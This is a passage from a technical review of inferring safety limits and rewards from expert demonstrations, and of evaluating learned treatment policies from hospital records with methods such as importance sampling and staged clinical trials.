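A car approaching a barrier at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can slow by 8 metres per second every second. A careful driver going that fast never gets closer than 25 metres, so the inferred limit forbids being within that distance at that speed, as well as hitting the barrier. On a wet road with half the braking power, the car needs 50 metres, and a policy that starts braking at the old limit will hit the barrier. With better brakes, the old limit would be stricter than necessary.

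Learning the larger set makes it easier to compute a safe policy, since the policy only has to avoid entering it. But the set depends on the dynamics, as an action value does, and analysts usually infer goals in order to use them elsewhere. The paper suggests collecting demonstrations under varied dynamics, learning a limit from each, and keeping only what all the limits forbid. For the two roads, that leaves the 25 metres nearest the barrier. Demonstrations with ever better brakes would shrink the forbidden region towards the barrier. The analyst would then have to work out the stopping distance for each new car.

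### Forty demonstrations without a violation

Flawless demonstrations may still teach a learner little about safety. For *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded people steering simulated robots from a keyboard, with 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks, and the people never incurred a cost.

Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, receives the task reward but not the costs, and learns action values without an explicit safety limit. A classifier estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations. The algorithm penalises unfamiliar states and pushes the value of actions there below that of a matched demonstrated action. The penalty applies step by step, so the learner can still gain by returning to familiar states. They criticise earlier methods for multiplying safety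 probabilities over a whole history. With 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, the product is 37%, which can make a policy far too conservative.

SafeQIL interacts with the simulator throughout training, so it isn't an offline method. The table compares it with VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over constraints, and with a standard learner that doesn't account for safety. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

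| Task | People | SafeQIL | VICRL | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 11.4, 0 | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 27.5, 49 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3, 0 | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 58.8, 392 |
| Press buttons | 14.1, 0 | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 19.5, 299 |
| Push a box | 7.5, 0 | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 1.5, 245 |

SafeQIL incurred 30% to 92% less cost than the learner that ignored safety, but still far more than the people, who incurred none. On the last two tasks, it gave up so much reward that it barely performed them. VICRL had lower average costs on three tasks, though its lead on the box-pushing task was tiny compared with the variation between runs. On the goal-reaching task, it incurred more cost than the learner that ignored safety.

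### Adding examples of what to avoid

Some researchers give the learner records of bad behaviour as well. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, used 50 "non-preferred" histories, which earned high rewards but broke safety limits, and 200 unlabelled histories that mixed safe and unsafe behaviour. Nobody marked which steps were dangerous, and the algorithm saw no rewards or costs. It works entirely offline:

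1. Draw one group of histories from the bad examples and an equally large group from the unlabelled ones.
2. Estimate a cost between 0 and 1 for every step, add up the discounted costs in each history, and average them over the group.
3. Adjust the cost function so that the bad group scores higher.
4. Clone the unlabelled behaviour, giving less weight to histories with high estimated costs.

The groups matter because a single unlabelled history may be as bad as the labelled ones. If only 10% of the unlabelled histories are safe, a group of 64 drawn at random still has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one safe history. In a test with a swimming robot, larger groups produced safer policies until the benefit levelled off.

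Across six simulated tasks, Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL's median safety performance was 3.7 times better than that of the best competing method. SafeMIL was clearly ahead on the three tasks with speed limits and on one of the three navigation tasks. However, the test data were unusually tidy, because the unlabelled histories came only from the safest and most dangerous quarters of the available runs.

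OSIL, which the same researchers published in 2026, drops that simplification and accepts unlabelled histories with any level of cost. It also learns from whole-history comparisons, but adds a training term that makes the cost model treat steps from the same history as similar. It then estimates the long-run cost of each action and trains a policy to copy the unlabelled histories while keeping that cost low. OSIL uses copying in place of a reward because it assumes the unlabelled histories were already successful at the task.

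Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best alternative across the same six tasks. This factor and SafeMIL's both compare cost with that of a policy trained on the true rewards and costs, so neither translates directly into a number of accidents avoided. The learned costs tracked the true totals well on three tasks and only partly on the other three. Safety declined gradually as the researchers reduced the bad examples from 50 to 5. OSIL still beat the alternatives when a fifth of the examples were mislabelled.

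Unlike a careful expert's records, bad examples show what happens after someone crosses a limit, and they include a judgement that the behaviour was wrong. Suppose a hospital has flagged ten double doses. These cases show that the dose was available and that someone had considered it, which rules out two of the explanations for its absence from the clinician's log. They don't show whether an emergency would justify it. The flags also reflect the judgement of whoever made them, and Burnwal and colleagues warn that their method can learn that person's biases.

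The label applies to a whole history, so the algorithm has to infer which steps were unsafe. If most of the flagged doses happened at night, it may learn to treat night shifts as dangerous. Ordinary night shifts in the unlabelled records would help correct this, but only if there are enough of them.

### Why archives have few such examples

Burnwal and colleagues argue that bad examples often accumulate naturally, as with traffic accidents or drivers who run red lights. This is plausible for roads with cameras. Their own tests used examples from a public benchmark of simulated robots, where violations were plentiful and hurt nobody. If clinicians cross a limit once in 10,000 patients, an archive the size of MIMIC-III would contain only about four examples.

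OSIL also needs examples that succeeded at the task while breaking the limits. When the researchers instead used examples with high costs and low rewards, neither OSIL nor any competing method learned a safe policy on the two tasks they tried. They explain that a few examples can't cover the many ways to fail. In a hospital, the useful cases would be patients who received a dangerous dose and recovered anyway. Staff have less reason to report these cases than deaths, and the patient may never know about the dose.

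Even a reported near miss may be unusable if the incident report is stored in a separate system without the patient's measurements. Deaths in the treatment log can't replace these reports, because whether a patient died doesn't reliably show whether the treatment decision was good. To learn from near misses, a hospital would have to start recording them and link each one to the patient's condition and dose at the time.

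## Testing a recovered reward before anyone relies on it

An analyst who has estimated a reward can ask whether it predicts decisions outside the data used to fit it, whether it is the expert's reward, and whether a policy trained on it would be safe. A reward that predicts those decisions well may still differ from the expert's or lead to an unsafe policy, though people often treat the three questions as one.

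In the treatment example, three different rewards would score the same on new patients from the same ward: −1 for side effects and +3 for a stable patient, 0 and +2, or +2 and 0. Even the clinician's true reward could produce a dangerous policy. If the clinician doesn't consider kidney damage, a perfect estimate of their reward will omit it, and a policy trained on that reward will protect blood pressure even when doing so damages the kidneys.

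### Predicting new decisions

The easiest test is to hold back some records, fit the reward to the rest, and use it to predict the decisions in the held-back records. Where PIRLO's compatibility check is feasible, it can discard some rewards even before this test. The analyst should hold back all of a patient's rows instead of single rows, because rows from the same stay resemble each other.

The choice of score also matters, because the share of matched actions, which the intensive care studies reported, can miss errors in the recovered reward. Suppose the analyst estimates the clinician's value gap as 0.1 when it is actually 2. Treating is the more likely action under either estimate, so both lead to a forecast of "treat" for everyone, which is right 88% of the time. The average log-likelihood per decision does show the error, since it is −0.66 for the wrong gap and −0.37 for the right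 one.

Test patients chosen at random come from the same hospital and the same years as the rest. Zhao recommends splitting by site and period as well, because random splits conceal differences between institutions and changes in practice. If the reward fails at a second hospital, the reason is hard to identify, since clinicians there might have different priorities, or have the same priorities but use a different drug. It helps to compare the reward with a clone fitted to the same records. If the reward predicts better than the clone after conditions change, it has probably captured something the clone missed. If they do equally well, the analyst can use either one to forecast decisions under similar conditions.

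### Simulated experts and other assumptions

A real clinician's reward is unknown, so testing whether a method can recover a reward requires a simulated expert. An analyst can choose a reward and simulate the log of an expert who acts on it, with the same number and mix of patients as the real log. The analyst then checks whether the method recovers the chosen reward. If it doesn't, the analyst should not trust the method on the real log.

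The simulation should also include a change in conditions. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) describes a test that took rewards learned from one simulated ant robot and reused them on a disabled version. IQ-Learn's reward failed to transfer, which the paper attributes to the method's inability to separate the reward from the expert's actions and the original dynamics.

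If every simulated expert satisfies a method's assumptions, success shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold, so some simulated experts should break them. In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), the algorithm inferred rewards far less accurately when it assumed that everyone was noisily rational than when it knew the form of their irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a poor reward nearby because they can't see a better one further away. A model that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

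An analyst can check real records for the same weakness by refitting the reward under different assumptions. Suppose each stable day is worth 1 to the clinician, treatment brings five stable days, and the value gap is 2.

| Days ahead the clinician considers | Inferred reward for side effects | Treated if paperwork adds a burden of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 73% |
| 3 | −1 | 73% |
| 5 | −3 | 73% |

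The forecast for the paperwork survives all three assumptions. The claim that the clinician dislikes side effects does not.

The list of available actions also needs checking. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a wrong list can, in the extreme case, push the estimate towards the opposite of the true reward. For example, if a ward stocks only a low dose, a clinician who would like to give more will always choose that dose over nothing. An analyst who believes the options were low, medium and high will conclude that the clinician wants to give as little as possible.

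*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, which fits the warning from Skalse and Abate. Hong and Bhatia also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. If clinicians meet those conditions, better models of them should give better rewards, but the analyst still has to argue that they do.

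### Expert review

Expert review is more demanding because it takes clinicians' time. For *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift*, a physiotherapist examined the design of a stroke rehabilitation system, including its reward function, and then judged 72 cases, choosing one of four actions in each before seeing the system's recommendation. This order is a good safeguard because people who see a plausible answer first tend to agree with it. But one physiotherapist's judgments can't show whether others would agree.

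Reviewers of an inferred reward need a similar safeguard. An analyst could show the clinician all three rewards from the treatment example, unlabelled, and ask which one describes their priorities. If the clinician finds all three plausible, their approval of any one is weak evidence that it is right. If they deny liking side effects, the analyst has a reason to drop the reward of +2 and 0, which the log alone couldn't provide. The clinician's answers may still be wrong, because people don't always know what drives their own decisions.

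### Prediction after a real change

A change in practice can distinguish between rewards that agree on all the old data. With a drug that works half the time, the three rewards in the example predict treatment rates of 62%, 73% and 88%. If the clinician's true rate is 62%, about 140 patients would give the analyst an 80% chance of ruling out the reward that predicts 73%. The analyst should write down the forecasts before seeing any records made after the change, because it will otherwise be tempting to adjust the reward until it fits.

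Small changes make weak tests because the competing predictions are hard to tell apart. If the new drug works 95% of the time, the predicted rates are 86.4%, 87.0% and 88.1%, and separating the closest two would take about 27,000 patients. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics, but its conditions for transfer to any dynamics require at least two sufficiently different settings. A reward that passes a test on a slightly different drug can therefore still fail on a very different one.

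An archive may contain several past changes, and the analyst can work out which would be most informative. Villin and colleagues measure informativeness by how much the expert's policy would shift if part of the reward shifted slightly. They also prove that the possible loss in a new setting is largest where the expert's behaviour would add most to what the existing data reveal, so a test is most needed there.

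Correctly predicting the expert's behavior after a large change is the best evidence so far that the recovered reward is the expert's. However, an expert with a mistaken belief about the drug could still act like one with a different reward.

### Scoring a policy from old records

Whether a policy is safe depends on what happens to patients, so it needs a different kind of test. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under another one. A common method is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

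weight of a record = product, over its steps, of (new policy's probability of the recorded action ÷ clinicians' probability of it)

Suppose 1,000 similar patients each need one decision. The clinician treats 880, of whom 792 survive, and lets 120 wait, of whom 72 survive. To evaluate a policy that treats half of all patients, we give each treated patient a weight of 0.5 / 0.88 = 0.57 and each waiting patient a weight of 0.5 / 0.12 = 4.17. The weighted survivors total 450 + 300 = 750, so the estimated survival rate is 75%. This is correct, since half the patients would have a 90% survival rate and the other half 60%.

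Because the 120 patients who waited carry half the total weight, the 1,000 patients provide about as much evidence as 422 equally weighted ones. This number, the *effective sample size*, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

This loss becomes severe when records have many steps. If a policy always picks the same action in a given state, a single mismatch gives the whole record a weight of zero. Suppose the policy matches the clinicians' action 80% of the time at each step, and treat the steps as independent. Then 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of ten-step records keep a nonzero weight, but only 1% of twenty-step records do. Of 1,000 twenty-step records, about 12 would remain, and one more death among them would raise the estimated death rate by about 8 percentage points. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that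 the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps, and proposes leaving states where the choice of action hardly affects the outcome out of the weights.

The weights are also accurate only if the analyst's estimate of the clinicians' policy is accurate. If the clinicians take the recorded action 80% of the time at each step and the analyst estimates 75%, the weight of a ten-step record will be almost twice as large as it should be.

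Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how few patients can count towards the evaluation of a learned policy on real sepsis records. Their test data covered 3,855 patients, with a decision every four hours. On average, only 25 patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action left only 167 patients with a non-zero weight.

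In one study, an estimator ranked never treating anyone above every other policy. It could evaluate that policy only on patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns of a similar problem with critical patients. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from them, so the records of those who died get almost no weight when evaluating a policy that withholds it.

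The team behind the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that learned sepsis treatment from hospital records, defended its use of importance sampling in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They saw no sign that the method favoured the least sick patients, and they had calculated confidence bounds by bootstrapping (redrawing patients from the sample many times), but they accepted that off-policy evaluation is very difficult. Bootstrapping can't add kinds of patients that the sample lacks. If 25 patients have all the importance weight and none of them died, the estimated death rate is zero in every redrawn sample, although a true rate of 11% would be consistent with the data.

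More recent work reports the effective sample size, which makes the problem visible. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, evaluated policies on a scale where 100 means every patient survives. Estimated values were close to 100 when the effective sample was small and fell as it grew. One policy scored 96.9, above the clinicians' 94.1, with an effective sample of about two patients. Sun and Tang set minimum effective sample sizes when choosing policies, though they acknowledge picking the cutoffs by hand.

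### Models, corrections and circular scores

A *model-based* estimate predicts what would happen under the new policy, so it needs no weights. It varies less from sample to sample, but errors in the model also affect the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with a discount for each step. Given the average length of stay, a policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50. They used a model to estimate the learned policy's score and got about 70, which would have required zero deaths and much shorter stays.

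A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. Suppose a model predicts that 95% of treated patients survive, but only 90% do. For a policy that always treats, the estimate starts at 95%, and the average weighted error in the records, −5 points, lowers it to 90%. When only a few patients have any weight, the correction is unreliable. In the sepsis study, the doubly robust estimates retained some of the model's overestimate.

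Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate and treating any disagreement between them as a finding. Sun and Tang found a policy that scored 90.6 by importance sampling and 96.4 by a model-based method, one below and the other above the clinicians' 94.1. Estimates that agree can still be wrong, because a clinical sign that is missing from the records and affects both treatment and survival can bias them all in the same direction.

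As a simpler check, some researchers plot death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. Death rates are usually lowest where the gap is zero, but this isn't good evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses looks good on this plot.

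Clinicians could fill some of the gaps in the records by judging what would have followed from actions nobody took. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) adds such judgements to the recorded data. With ideal judgements in a sepsis simulator, the effective sample size was 994 out of 1,000. Real judgements would be less accurate, especially about treatments the clinicians had never seen.

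All these methods need some measure of how well each patient did, and using the inferred reward as that measure is circular. Suppose the drug works for only one patient in five. Under the true reward, treating is worth −1 for side effects plus an expected 0.6 for stability, or −0.4 in total, and the clinician treats 40% of patients. An analyst who wrongly inferred +2 for side effects and 0 for stability would train a policy that treats everyone, and that policy would score well under the same wrong reward.

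| Policy | Score under the inferred reward | Score under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| The clinician | 0.8 | −0.16 |

Perfect off-policy evaluation would confirm that the policy beats the clinician by 2.0 to 0.8, when it is actually worse.

Scoring with a separate reward removes this circularity, but that reward needs its own justification. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) used language models to write rewards for three intensive care tasks, then scored every policy with another reward, written by a language model not involved in training. For sepsis, their best policy scored −12.4 and the clinicians −54.5, which they report as a 77% improvement. That percentage depends on where zero lies on the scale. Adding 100 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the improvement to 93%.

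Xu and colleagues' best sepsis policy matched the clinicians' exact action in only 28% of hourly steps among survivors. If the policy chose a single action at each step and the steps were independent, about three in a million ten-hour records would match throughout. They say that clinical rewards can't be verified offline and that their method needs prospective validation. Recorded outcomes such as survival are a better measure, though they leave out much of what patients care about.

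### A bound on the possible loss

Instead of picking one reward, an analyst can ask how badly a policy might do under any reward that the demonstrations leave plausible. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a Bayesian method for this. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Draw many rewards from the probability distribution that the demonstrations imply.
2. For each one, calculate how far the policy falls short of the best possible policy.
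3. Sort these losses and report a high percentile, such as the 95th, with an allowance for having drawn only a limited number of rewards.

At least 59 independent draws are needed for a 95% chance that the largest loss drawn reaches the true 95th percentile. Brown compared the bounds with an older kind on 200 random navigation tasks, and also used the bounds to rank three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving.

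The result is a bound on regret by the demonstrator's own standards, so it can't protect patients from a harm the demonstrator ignores. It also depends on the prior. For example, the policy that treats everyone with the drug that works one time in five loses 0.4 under the true reward and nothing under the other two rewards. Records from the original ward fit all three equally well, so their probabilities come only from the prior, as with AVRIL. The 95% bound is 0.4 if each reward has a probability of one-third, but zero if the true reward has a probability of 4%.

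### From old records to a trial

Zhao's review divides the evidence for a healthcare policy into six successive stages: formulation, identification, estimation, stress testing, prospective evaluation and lifecycle monitoring. An analyst can complete the first four with old records, by checking that the problem makes clinical sense, that the data can support the comparison, that the policy's estimated value is good, and that it stays good under other assumptions. Zhao argues that if small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, the study has revealed a problem with the reward rather than identified the best policy.

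The later steps involve current patients. The table lists the steps in their usual order and shows what a good result at each one seems to justify.

| Step | What happens | What a good result would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective study | Analysts test the policy on old records | Choosing a candidate for silent running |
| Silent running | The policy makes recommendations that nobody acts on | Showing its advice to a few clinicians |
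| Supervised advice | Clinicians see the advice and can overrule it | Starting a controlled trial |
| Controlled trial | Chance decides which patients or wards use the system | Using it for similar patients under similar conditions |
| Monitoring | Staff track outcomes, overrides and changes in the data | Continuing to use it |

Silent running is a good test of an inferred reward because the analyst can record forecasts of the clinicians' decisions before they make them. It is a much weaker test of the policy's safety. When the policy recommends waiting and the clinician treats, nobody learns what would have happened if the clinician had waited.

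Supervised advice tests clinicians and software together, and it changes the records. Suppose the software always recommends treatment, and the clinician follows it half the time and otherwise decides as before. The treatment rate rises from 88% to 94%. An analyst who later fits a reward to those decisions will find a value gap of 2.75 instead of 2, and the increase will come from the software's advice.

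A trial can show whether patients do better under a policy based on the recovered reward, but it needs many patients. Researchers would need about 6,300 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 21% to 19%. A successful trial would support the policy, but it wouldn't show that the recovered reward was the expert's. A hospital board that only wants to know its clinicians' priorities doesn't need a trial, and would learn more by checking how well the reward predicts their decisions after a change in practice.

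Few published systems seem to have reached the later stages of testing. Liu and colleagues reviewed 21 intensive care studies from 2010 to 2019 and called for validation in real clinical settings. Zhao reviewed work up to 2025 and found that the field was still mostly retrospective, and acute-care studies commonly relied on one or two databases. Studies of health apps are more often randomised, but they tend to measure immediate behaviour instead of lasting health. Zhao's review is a selective survey by one author and doesn't count how many systems have reached each stage.

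Existing prospective work provides little evidence about inferred rewards in medicine. Islam's classroom experiment tested a policy learned from people's decisions, but the stakes were low. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* reports a pilot with patients. Its developers set the reward by hand to favour completed exercises and steady participation, and deliberately left out clinical outcomes. A pilot like this can show that such a system is workable, but not that a reward inferred from clinicians would be safe to use.

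The retrospective study *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* says its learned policy for herbal prescriptions is a source of hypotheses, and that the policy needs prospective trials before routine use. It also warns that patients whose care matched the policy may simply have received better care in other ways.
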